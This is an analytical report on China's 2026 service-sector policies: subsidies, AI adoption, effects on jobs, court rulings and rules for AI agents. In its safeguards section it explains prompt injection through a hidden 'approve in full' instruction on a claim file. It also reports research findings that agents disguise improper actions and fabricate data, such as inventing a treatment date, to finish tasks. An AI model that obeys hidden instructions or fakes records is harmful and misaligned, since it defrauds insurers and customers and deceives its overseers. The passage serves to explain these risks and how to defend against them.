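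The interest subsidies in the guidelines also work through the banks. Shanghai says it will apply them to loans for businesses in key services. If the subsidy were one percentage point, a design studio with a loan of 3 million yuan would save 30,000 yuan a year, but only a studio that can get a loan would benefit. Shaanxi is addressing access to loans more directly by setting up a scheme to compensate banks for part of the risk of lending to service firms.

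Cities offer the most visible sums for AI projects, often under policies for other sectors. A developer of AI coding models or industrial agents can get up to 20 million yuan under 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026). The Xiamen municipal government offers up to 30 million yuan for a new AI innovation platform. These are maximum amounts, so they don't show how much anyone has received.

### The record of earlier campaigns

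Officials who believe in this way of governing can point to the software industry. 中国电子报 reported that the industry's national revenue rose from 4.28 trillion yuan in 2015 to 8.16 trillion in 2020, or 13.8% a year. In Shanghai, software and information services grew by 81.6% over the same five years, and the city's software plan for 2021 to 2025 described the goals of its earlier plan as "basically completed".

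According to these figures, Chinese plans often meet their targets, but that does not mean the plans caused the growth. Shanghai had money, talent and a detailed plan, but revenue in its software industry proper rose by 81.4%, compared with 91% nationally. Smartphones and online shopping probably contributed more to software firms' growth in those years than any municipal plan.

Tian Lihui, a professor at Nankai University, told Economic Information Daily that the new fund rules were well designed, because the central government picks the major projects itself and leaves provinces some freedom with the rest. But he warned that many results in services are hard to measure, which tempts officials to embellish their performance data. He wants outside evaluators, and checks to stop applicants from splitting one project into several or claiming money for the same project twice.

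He has good reason to worry. An inspector can count new buses, whereas "AI-enabled elderly care" could mean almost anything.

Duplication is the other familiar complaint. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, told his province's service conference to set different directions for different services. Provincial plans still look rather alike. Guangdong wants general-purpose large models, and Anhui wants to speed up work on its own language models and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change, according to 安徽新闻网's *力争到2030年服务业占GDP六成* (2026). Shanghai, Jiangsu and Chongqing are all promoting industrial software. In Xiamen, a company with an AI platform can seek support from both the city and Fujian province.

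Some of this overlap is useful. Two provinces can both benefit from paying for better nursing homes, because both have old people who need care. Rival software firms can push each other to improve. Overlap in foundation models is less useful, because each model takes a lot of scarce compute to train and anyone can already download good Chinese ones. Anhui's service firms would probably gain more from help in using an existing model than from a new local one.

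The most recent evidence comes from the AI+ initiative itself. In August 2025 the State Council asked officials to cultivate AI application service providers. A year later, MIIT listed the remaining problems: nobody had a clear count of the providers, the quality of their work was uneven, and their business models did not yet cover their costs. The campaign had drawn firms into the market without giving them enough steady customers, which may be why MIIT now emphasizes purchases so heavily.

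### Purchases and use

Trivium China reads the April guidelines as nudging state-owned enterprises towards AI agents, which is consistent with what those companies had already been told. In February Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the agency that supervises the central government's companies, told them to promote AI across the economy and provide computing infrastructure, according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026). A state-owned bank or airline that buys agents can therefore follow both the guidelines and Zhang's instructions.

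Such orders could help the market start by giving providers income and experience. A supplier that has made an agent work at a state-owned shipping line can sell a cheaper version to smaller shipping companies. But a manager who buys an agent to show compliance has little reason to make the staff use it, so a signed contract is poor evidence that a service has changed.

Use is easier to judge from token counts, which suppliers already keep for billing. The brokerage SDIC Securities, which 祝 quotes, calls token consumption a key measure of how far a company has adopted AI. But MIIT also wants companies to buy more tokens. Once officials reward those purchases, firms have a reason to buy more than they need, which makes the measure less reliable.

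Cities are trying to reach ordinary users as well. Hangzhou's draft plan includes "experience vouchers" for AI products and an "AI scenario exchange" (殷 and 汤, 2026, *锚定“两地一中心”，2030年突破2万亿 杭州服务业扩能提质“路线图”出炉*). The exchange would presumably match firms that sell AI with organisations that have problems to solve. An advantage of vouchers is that customers choose the product, so a useless one should attract few customers.

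The results that the NDRC presented in September contain little about AI. China National Radio's *服务业扩能提质跑出“加速度”* (2026) reports that AI's spread through many industries was "accelerating" but gives no figure for how many service firms use it. Zhejiang said that "smart consumption" had grown by 85%, and cited a digital shopping district in Hangzhou. That category could include many sales of consumer devices such as headphones and robot vacuum cleaners.

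Most of the changes that people could notice were of other kinds. Over the summer, 1,200 museums stayed open longer. The subsidy for elderly care went nationwide. Another 91 foreign-invested companies joined the pilot for value-added telecommunications after the April conference, bringing the total to 221, so at least one of the promises on opening up has had a measurable result. Exports of services rose by 17.1% in the first seven months, but they had already grown by 15.9% in the first five, and easier visas and tax refunds for tourists explain part of the increase.

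Li Chunfang of the NDRC also said that more than 60% of the priority work had made clear progress. The NDRC coordinates that work, so it was in effect assessing itself. A month later the State Council discussed services for the fourth time in 2026 and again told officials to remove hidden barriers to private investment, 上海证券报 reported. Officials have been much quicker to write plans than to give up their powers to decide who may open a clinic or bid for a contract.

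For AI, the most useful evidence would be an update of the official figure on adoption, which was 20.2% of larger service firms in 2024. A sharp rise by 2026 would show that adoption is spreading, but not that the guidelines caused it, because models have also become much better and cheaper. To separate the effect of the guidelines from that of better models, researchers could compare firms that received vouchers or subsidised loans with similar firms that applied and narrowly missed out. Shanghai and Shenzhen should already have most of the records needed, because their officials check every application.

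## Whether AI in services will add or remove jobs

Creating jobs is one of the main reasons Chinese leaders give for expanding services. But the April guidelines promote coding tools and agents, which let a company do the same work with fewer people. Services employed 357.98 million people at the end of 2025, or 49.4% of all workers, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to boost services sector employment* (2026). Xinhua calls the sector a primary engine of job creation and reports that its share of employment has risen by 1.7 percentage points since 2020.

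That share overstates job growth in services. According to the National Bureau of Statistics, about 751 million people in China had work at the end of 2020. Services employed 47.7% of them, or about 358 million, and employed almost the same number five years later. The share rose because total employment fell to about 725 million. Over the same period, the sector's value added grew by more than a third at current prices, so service employers were already producing much more without adding staff, mostly before AI agents existed.

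### Why officials expect more work

The General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the official view in its October 2026 opinions on AI and employment (Guo Ban Fa [2026] No. 29). It argues that AI can make services better and more varied, so people will buy more of them and the sector will be able to employ more people. It also expects new occupations, such as AI trainer, and wants central and western provinces to take on data labelling. Labellers mark up the examples that models learn from, for instance by outlining the tumour in a scan.

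A commentary on 环球网 in the spring was even more optimistic. It reported that the authorities had published over 70 new occupations in recent years, and that there were 3.5 openings for every AI specialist looking for work. The ratio is good news for AI specialists, but it doesn't show how many jobs there are.

The available counts of AI-related jobs are small. In their review *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, the Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) cite an official figure of 85,000 labellers at China's seven data-labelling bases in September 2025. That is one labeller for every 4,200 service workers. Others work outside the bases, but even a hundred times as many labellers would make up only 2.4% of service jobs. Data centres need few staff once they are running. Adapting models to individual firms looks more promising as a source of jobs, because every hospital and freight company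 has its own records and practices, though coding tools will speed up that work too.

Ordinary services could absorb far more people. Li and Wang point out that richer families spend more on services such as health care, education and entertainment, which need a lot of labour. If AI makes the country richer, new jobs in nursing homes could replace those lost in banks, though the bank clerks may not want the new jobs or be able to do them.

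### The fear of a gap

The opposing worry is mostly about timing. A company can switch its customer service to an AI system in a few months, while a 45-year-old call-centre worker may need years to settle into another occupation.

Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's central school, compares the present with the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's Industrial Revolution when output rose but wages barely did. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, he describes such pauses as temporary and blames them on how people organise production, not on the technology. Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers the effect on jobs highly uncertain and wants institutions ready before it arrives. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University wants a better safety net to keep incomes stable during the transition, and none of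 the three predicts permanent mass unemployment.

Coding, customer service and clerical jobs are obvious candidates for early losses because much of the work is reading and writing text on a screen. Li and Wang say the ability to do such work distinguishes generative AI from earlier machines, which mainly replaced physical and rule-based work. Many graduates start their careers in these jobs, and a record number graduated in 2026. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of the year, which Xinhua describes as generally stable, but the rate among young people can be much higher than the average for all ages.

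Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, takes a position in between. He warns against exaggerating AI's effect but would regulate job losses that bring society no benefit. This would be hard to apply. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with an AI agent that customers dislike, the bank will still say that the savings allow it to charge less.

### How much demand has to grow

Suppose 100 people at an insurer handle 100,000 claims a year, and AI cuts the labour needed for each claim by 20%. Eighty people can then do the same work. To keep all 100 busy, the insurer needs 125,000 claims, or 25% more, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If AI halves the labour per claim, the number of claims has to double.

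Some savings are much larger. As a rough illustration, if a series at the Changsha animation studio used to take 30 people two months and now takes six people two weeks, labour per series has fallen by about 95%. At that rate, the industry would have to make about twenty times as many series to employ as many people as before.

Lower prices usually bring in the extra customers. If wages were the insurer's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 20%. If wages are half of its costs, the price can fall by only 10%, but demand must still rise by 25% to save the jobs. The AI supplier's fee reduces the price cut further. Li and Wang describe a model by Athey and Morton (2025) in which a powerful foreign supplier takes much of the gain in fees, leaving little for local customers. China's cheap open-weight models make this less likely. That is an argument for self-reliance,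 though supporters of self-reliance rarely use it.

Demand also responds to price much more in some services than in others. Cheaper processing doesn't give people more reason to make insurance claims, but a family that can afford a carer for two mornings a week might well pay for four if the price fell. Cai wants the government to nurture services where demand responds strongly to price and productivity is low, which describes home care far better than claims processing.

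If prices stay flat, the national target requires real output across the whole service sector to grow by roughly 24% between 2025 and 2030. Employment would then rise only if output per worker grew by less than that, or less than 4.4% a year.

| Growth in output per worker, 2025–2030 | Per year | Change in service jobs if output grows 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | Up 46 million |
| 20% | 3.7% | Up 12 million |
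| 24% | 4.4% | No change |
| 30% | 5.4% | Down 17 million |
| 40% | 7.0% | Down 41 million |

Productivity growth since 2020 has probably been closer to the 30% row than to the 20% row, even after allowing for price rises. The service sector could therefore lose jobs even without AI if it only just met its target. If output instead kept growing at the early 2026 rate of 5.2% a year, it would be 29% higher in 2030, and the sector could keep almost all its present workforce even if productivity rose by 30%.

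Fewer jobs would not necessarily raise unemployment, because China's workforce is ageing. Total employment fell by about 26 million between 2020 and 2025 without a surge in the overall unemployment rate. But retirements only help if they open up the kinds of jobs people are looking for, and a computer science graduate is not looking for a retired cleaner's job.

Demand was weak in late 2026. The statistics bureau's index of service activity fell to 49.7 in November, according to *16部门，最新印发！* on the 证券时报 website. A reading below 50 means activity is shrinking. Retail and property were among the weak industries. Finance and telecommunications were growing quickly, but they also do much of the paperwork and customer service that AI can take over.

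### Jobs as bundles of tasks

AI rarely takes over every part of a job, so it can automate some tasks without eliminating the job. Li and Wang describe a model by Hampole and colleagues (2025) that separates three effects. Employers need fewer people in an occupation if AI can do many of its important tasks. They need more people if AI does only a few of the tasks, because workers can spend the time saved on the rest. A company that becomes more productive may also win customers and hire.

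A nurse who spends a fifth of each shift on records can spend that time with patients once AI writes the records. A telephone agent who answers the same ten questions all day has no other work to move on to once AI answers them. Programmers are in between because, besides writing code, they have to find out what the customer wants and check that the software works. Legal Daily reports that the industry ministry expects software development to move from "manual writing" to "human-machine collaboration", which could mean that the same team writes more software or that half of the team writes the same amount.

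In another model that Li and Wang discuss, by Autor and Thompson (2025), AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If AI does an accountant's simple tasks, the remaining work needs more judgement, so pay may rise but fewer people qualify. If AI does the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job and pay may fall.

*2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表*, an analysis of over a billion job advertisements worldwide by the consulting and accounting firm PwC, puts 22% of advertised jobs in the first group and 52% in the second. If those shares are even roughly right for China, lower pay could be a more common problem than lost jobs.

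### What researchers have measured in China

The Chinese evidence shows more clearly which jobs AI could affect than how many it has removed. Zhang Dandan and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.25 million job advertisements posted on the recruitment site Zhaopin between January 2018 and May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to 2,087 work activities in O*NET, an American database of occupations, and used AI tools to score how easily a large language model could replace each activity. They combined the scores, weighted by each activity's importance, into an exposure figure for each job and then for each occupation.

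The results correlated strongly with an index built on American jobs but did not match it completely. A "sales" or "administrative assistant" job in Chengdu may involve different work from one in Chicago. Exposure also measures only what AI might be able to do. One law firm may leave an exposed job alone for years because its partners don't trust the software, while another may use AI to take on more clients.

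Mo Yiqing and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection from another recruitment site, 51job. It covers 73 million advertisements for about 300 million vacancies, placed by 2.54 million companies between 2014 and 2024. Cities with more advertised vacancies also had more people in work, so the data reflect fairly well where people work. They cover young, educated and better-paid city workers best, and traditional industries and low-skilled work less well, so they are more useful for studying programmers than cleaners or cooks.

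Job advertisements also show only new hiring. A company that stops advertising for clerks may have replaced them with AI, or its existing clerks may have stopped leaving. Both collections end in 2024, before the recent spread of AI agents, and only a fifth of larger service firms used AI that year.

Most of the evidence that companies using AI also hire more is international. PwC found that the companies with the largest productivity gains had raised pay and taken on staff. But successful companies can afford both AI and new employees, so AI did not necessarily cause the hiring. These companies may also have taken customers from competitors that then cut jobs, so total employment could have fallen. PwC also advises companies on AI, which gives it an interest in optimistic findings.

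On this evidence, total service employment could fall sharply before 2030, but it seems more likely to stay roughly flat, with fewer beginners in office jobs and more workers in care. The General Office has ordered a special survey of AI adoption, the jobs AI creates and replaces, and changes in skills. The survey could provide much better figures if the government publishes them.

### The government's answer

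The government has been promising to deal with the problem for over a year. The AI+ opinions of August 2025 called for more training and better assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on the subject, Li Lei (2026) reported in China Daily's *New policies seek to boost employment*. A national "employment-first" plan followed in June. Huang writes in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that it combines new AI-related jobs with stable employment in labour-intensive industries. Its nine tasks include help for young people and an early-warning system, according to LexisNexis' *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy*.

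The General Office issued the promised document in October as a set of opinions. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that it contains 18 tasks in six areas. The General Office wants AI used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and wants employers in labour-intensive industries to be cautious about how widely and quickly they introduce it. It also encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs.

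The guidelines only encourage the buffer period, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule, and the General Office gives no minimum length for it. The provision on risk assessment is firmer. When officials review certain AI projects for market access, they must also assess the risk to jobs if the project could cause a large shock. For other projects, they only have to do so "in light of actual conditions". An ordinary company that buys an agent service may never go through such a review.

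Workers who lose their jobs are to get advice, training and, if they are insured, full and prompt unemployment benefits. Many freelancers and couriers are not insured, so they would not get the benefits. The General Office wants more people in flexible work to join the employees' pension scheme, and it wants to expand a pilot of work-injury insurance, but neither measure would replace the income a freelance translator loses when an AI system takes over the work.

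The industry ministry's September plan for AI in software also lists "employment-friendly development" among its tasks. The ministry hopes that new businesses in agent software and services will employ more workers. The plan again relies mostly on the demand argument and offers little protection to programmers whose employers need smaller teams.

### The notice from 16 departments

On 8 December the labour ministry announced a campaign for jobs in services, which it is running with 15 other departments. The campaign's ten fields closely follow the ten producer and consumer headings of the April guidelines, so it is in effect the guidelines' employment plan. By August officials had launched another initiative that also covered hotels and restaurants, according to the Shanghai government's *China outlines initiative to boost employment in service sector* (2026).

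The departments want more "high-quality" jobs in producer services and want to "stabilise and expand" employment in consumer services. For software, they list work in intelligent programming, data labelling, large-model applications and compute management, according to 第一财经's *16部门：扩大软件和信息服务行业就业容量* (2026). The published accounts give no target for the number of jobs in any field, so it will be hard to tell whether the campaign has succeeded.

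Some of the instructions work against each other. The departments want companies to build smart multi-level warehouses faster and also to create more jobs in sorting goods, a task that such warehouses automate. A new warehouse built on empty land might still add jobs, but it would probably employ fewer people per parcel than an old one.

Job growth is more plausible in care. Xinhua's *我国部署开展服务业发展促就业行动* (2026) lists help with meals and bathing, rehabilitation, family doctors' services and affordable childcare. Families need these services, and software can do little of the physical work. The departments also want fair pay for skilled workers and action against illegal job agencies and labour contractors, which might make care work more attractive.

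The guidelines rely largely on existing funding tools, including interest subsidies, the central bank's relending for elderly care and various employment subsidies. An interest subsidy makes it cheaper to borrow for machines as well as for new premises, so it could reduce employment in a warehouse while increasing it in a nursery. Subsidies tied to hiring are better suited to raising employment. Under one provision, public employment agencies that recruit for domestic-service companies are paid according to how much work they do and its results.

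### Dismissals in court

Chinese courts have given some protection to workers who already have a contract. Labour law lets an employer end a contract on a month's notice if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that it can't be carried out and the two sides fail to agree on new terms. Companies have tried to treat AI as such a change.

A court in Hangzhou ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a quality-inspection supervisor whom it replaced with AI, and awarded the supervisor 261,695 yuan (about $39,000), according to 新闻日日睇 (2026), in *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万*. The court held that upgrading technology is a company's own decision, not an event beyond its control. The New York Times' *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由…裁判所の判決から見えた政府の意思* (2026) treats such rulings as a sign of what the government wants.

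The rulings make dismissal more expensive but do not prevent it. A company that saves 20,000 yuan a month by replacing an employee would recover the Hangzhou award in about 13 months, or somewhat longer after paying for the AI. Other courts do not have to follow the Hangzhou ruling. A national law could settle the question, and the State Council said in May that it was working on "comprehensive legislation" on AI (Phoebe Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls*). *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) found that the rulings had not reassured workers, who see the country's top leaders promoting AI while the economy is sluggish.

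Young people have the least protection. A company can avoid both the courts and the buffer period by not replacing employees who leave and hiring fewer graduates. Someone it never hired can't sue for unfair dismissal and probably has no unemployment insurance to claim. PwC's international data suggest that the remaining entry-level jobs are also becoming harder to get, since employers increasingly want beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI to show leadership and strategic thinking.

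The government mainly offers graduates training, and it aims to subsidise more than 10 million places in 2026 for workers of all kinds. A course in AI skills helps a graduate only if employers are hiring beginners. The employment subsidies in the December notice could help more if local governments used them to pay part of a graduate's wages in a first job as a programmer or accountant.

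## Whether safeguards keep pace with adoption

When an AI agent takes over a clerk's work, someone still has to be responsible for its mistakes. An agent can give wrong advice, leak personal data or act without authorisation. In finance, health, elderly care and government services, a mistake can cause someone to lose money or miss medical treatment. Many firms may also rely on the same few models, so one fault would affect all of them.

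Agents are already moving into several of these fields. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security company 360 (2026) wrote in *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* that agents were changing from helpful tools into drivers of core business, and gave cases from finance, government and medicine. 360 has an interest in this market, so ordinary firms may be further behind in adopting agents than the report suggests.

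### An insurance claim, step by step

Take again the agent that handles a health insurance claim from an uploaded hospital bill. Each step has its own way of going wrong.

| Step | Possible failure | A control that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the bill | Misreads 18,000 yuan as 1,800, or obeys an instruction hidden in the file | Check the amount against the hospital's record; never take orders from uploaded text |
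| Looks up the policy and earlier claims | Opens another customer's file, or sends medical details to an outside supplier | Access to one customer's records at a time |
| Decides whether the policy covers the treatment | Refuses a valid claim and gives a convincing but false reason | A person reviews refusals as well as payments |
| Enters the payment | Pays a claim nobody approved | A spending limit that the agent can't change |

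The hidden instruction in the first row is a "prompt injection". A large model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's document as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart. A fraudster could print "approve in full" in white letters on a white page, where a clerk wouldn't see it but the model might follow it.

Insurers will be tempted to check only the claims the agent pays, because wrong payments cost them money. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may give up, and then nobody notices the error. But checking every decision takes a lot of staff time, which the insurer bought the agent to save. At five minutes each, 1,000 claims a day take 83 hours to check, which is a day's work for more than ten full-time staff.

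AI agents can take unauthorised actions even when no fraudster is involved. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Chinese researchers have repeatedly found agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguised improper actions as legitimate ones. For instance, an agent told to clear a backlog might invent a missing treatment date instead of waiting for the receipt. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States and four allied countries recommended giving agents few permissions, logging their actions and requiring human approval for riskier ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

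When insurers share an AI model, they are more likely to fail at the same time, even if the average number of failures changes little. Suppose ten insurers each use a different model, and each model has a one in 20 chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten insurers fail in the same year is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model, it is one in 20. The average is five insurer failures per decade in both cases.

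Chinese standard-setters warned in 2025 that flaws could spread from widely used models to the products built on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found their remedy "unsatisfying" because it only called for stronger assessment of such flaws.

### What the guidelines leave to others

The State Council's service guidelines deal with safety in general terms. Their principles include coordinating development and regulation. The last of the twenty headings covers safety supervision across the service sector, which presumably applies to kitchens and lorries as much as to software. The State Council also promises better compliance checks for companies that send data abroad. This could help an insurer that shares records with a foreign parent, but not a customer whose records leak inside China.

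The detailed instructions on AI come from other documents, and three of them bear most directly on services.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it requires | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on large models in government, October 2025 | Government departments | Review of what models write (by people or by software), testing before launch, logs, protection of secrets | Departments must fix problems and report incidents; no penalty clause |
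| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Officials, who are to write and apply detailed rules for companies | Limits on what agents may decide; stricter control in sensitive sectors | Possible product recalls and bad credit ratings; no penalty clause |
| State Council meeting, 29 June 2026 | Ministries | Rules on testing and certification; supervision graded by risk | Nothing specified, and no deadline |

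Other laws still apply. A hospital that leaks patients' records can face fines under the Personal Information Protection Law whether or not an AI agent caused the leak.

### The rules for agents

The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued the opinions on agents on 8 May together with the NDRC and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Even when an agent decides alone, users keep the right to know what it decided and to overrule it.

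In the insurance example, the agent might sort documents on its own, submit a claim once the customer agrees, and leave any change of bank account to the customer. But the agencies don't say who counts as the user. The insurer pays for the agent and instructs it, while the customer bears the consequences. If "the user" is the insurer, the right to overrule the agent does little to help a customer whose claim the agent refused.

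The agencies also divide agents by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mostly on companies' own assessments, reports to regulators and rules set by platforms. The opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, though finance and health seem certain to be among them. The only sectors the agencies name when supporting mandatory standards are healthcare, transport, media and public security, so an insurer can't tell from the text which tests its agent will have to pass.

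Of the 38 numbered items in the opinions, ten concern safety and governance, and 19 describe uses that the agencies want to see. These include credit approval, diagnosis, help with official permits and, more tentatively, low-cost robots for elderly care. The title of Xinhua's report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), mentions both regulation and promotion.

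Like the service guidelines, the opinions don't have the force of law, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and big platform companies, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of Caixin's analysis. A small private insurer could therefore ignore them without much risk until its own regulator turns them into rules.

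### Large models in government offices

The requirements for government offices are more concrete. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the NDRC, allow large models only to support officials. For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should use only models that the developer has filed with the regulator. They must warn users of a model's limits, label what it writes, keep and audit logs, and test the system before launch. They must also guard against prompt injection and keep state secrets out of unclassified models.

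If a city's chatbot tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, under these rules she should at least see a warning, and officials should be able to find the exchange afterwards. The rules don't guarantee that a person checks the answer before she reads it, because departments may choose manual review, automatic controls or a comparison of several models.

The regulators also warned departments against adopting AI for show, telling them to avoid blind pursuit of technological leadership and "forced or ineffective usage". Chinese AI policy contains few such calls for restraint, and this one came only two months after the State Council set its adoption targets.

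However, the same guidance makes government more dependent on a few models. Under it, county governments should in principle use the models of the level above them instead of building their own. A province can protect one shared system better than a hundred counties could each protect their own, but a fault in that system could reach every county. Shanghai took this approach in a tender that budgeted almost 66 million yuan (about $10 million) for a set of common agents and knowledge bases on one city-wide platform. The platform gives access to several mainstream models, which somewhat reduces the dependence if officials can switch between them quickly.

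### The June meeting and grading by risk

On 29 June the State Council's executive meeting called for better rules on technology ethics, testing and certification, and for safety supervision that adapts over time and varies with risk, Xinhua reported. It also called for faster, large-scale commercial use of AI products and services. The published account doesn't cover what should happen if testing delays a launch.

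Under risk-based supervision, a tool that plans office parties faces fewer checks than one that recommends surgery. Chinese standard-setters had already outlined a scale for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it. Under such a scale, an AI claims agent at a national insurer would be rated riskier than the same agent at a small local one.

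The scale still needs detailed standards. AI Safety in China reported that in April 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, listed the grading of AI applications and the safety of agents among its priorities for the year. TC260 released the third version of its framework in September, and it focuses more on agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

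### Enforcement and court cases

Chinese regulators can change companies' behaviour quickly when they have a binding rule. In April the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules for AI that imitates a human companion, to take effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would switch off customised agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, by that date, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories.

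The companion rules require providers to assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They also provide for extra safety guidance for elderly users, so they could well apply to a talking companion in a care home. But they exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants, and so most of the agents that the service guidelines encourage firms to buy.

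Other enforcement in 2026 concerned content. The Cyberspace Administration sanctioned the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-made material properly (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Labels help people recognise fake videos but don't stop an AI agent from paying the wrong person.

The state has stronger tools for protecting personal data. Prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data security breaches, according to Dang's *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (2026). The figure doesn't separate cases that involved AI. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules that would bar AI companies from infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright, the news site Sina (新浪) reported.

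A person harmed by wrong advice can sue, but the user lost the best-known case. A chatbot gave a man named Liang false information and promised him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he produced official admissions documents. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, and City News Service reports that he lost because a machine can't make a legally binding promise on its developer's behalf. The Hangzhou Internet Court also found in December 2025 that the provider had taken reasonable care, according to the lawyers Song and Wang. The court considered whether the provider had screened out illegal content, warned users about errors and taken practical steps to improve accuracy, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

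A large supplier can pass that test fairly easily. A disclaimer would probably protect an insurer less, since the insurer owes the customer money under the policy whatever its agent wrote. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, which clarify fault, platform liability and the burden of proof, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). The burden of proof could decide many cases about agents, because the company holds the logs and the customer has only the refusal.

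The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature in March that judges had allowed a "margin for error" in technological innovation. But he warned that unchecked use of AI in the courtroom could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### Deploying first

Geopolitechs describes China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". Supporters can point to three safety frameworks in three years, each responding to new AI capabilities. Rules written before a technology is in use can also prove unsuitable. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law first and has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. China's companion rules took effect about three months after publication. But the European law already provides for fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its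 transparency duties.

Critics can point out that China's adoption goals are more precise than its safety duties. The country aims for over 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, a goal the Cyberspace Administration cited when explaining why it had written the agent opinions. The safety duties have no comparable figure, such as a share of medical agents that must pass an outside test. An official who wants a good assessment can report more agents in use, but gets little obvious credit for delaying one that isn't ready.

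Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in April that AI must remain safe and under human control, and Xinhua reported that he also called for stronger regulation. The principle is clear, but applying it requires specific decisions, such as who in a claims department can stop a payment. The agencies have left most of these decisions to later standards and to the companies.

Companies have begun to make their own voluntary commitments on AI agents. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on protecting personal data in agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a broader convention in November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include better security and user protection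 but also faster deployment in industry.

The critics currently have the stronger argument on finance and health. Regulators have shown they can act within months against consumer apps, where anyone with a phone can see the problem. A pattern of wrongly refused claims is much harder to see from outside, so correcting it depends on incident reports and audits. The guidance for government offices requires departments to report incidents and audit their logs, while the agent opinions are vaguer on both. Neither document requires anyone to publish the results, though supporters of the Chinese approach would have a much stronger case if regulators published them.

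Regulators also need people who can test agents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, while the experts often lack authority. Claims agents are easier to test than frontier models, but there will be far more of them. If each of the 3,000 AI service providers that the industry ministry wants by the end of 2027 installs agents for ten customers, regulators and outside testers will have 30,000 systems to sort by risk. The agent opinions set no target for how many to inspect.
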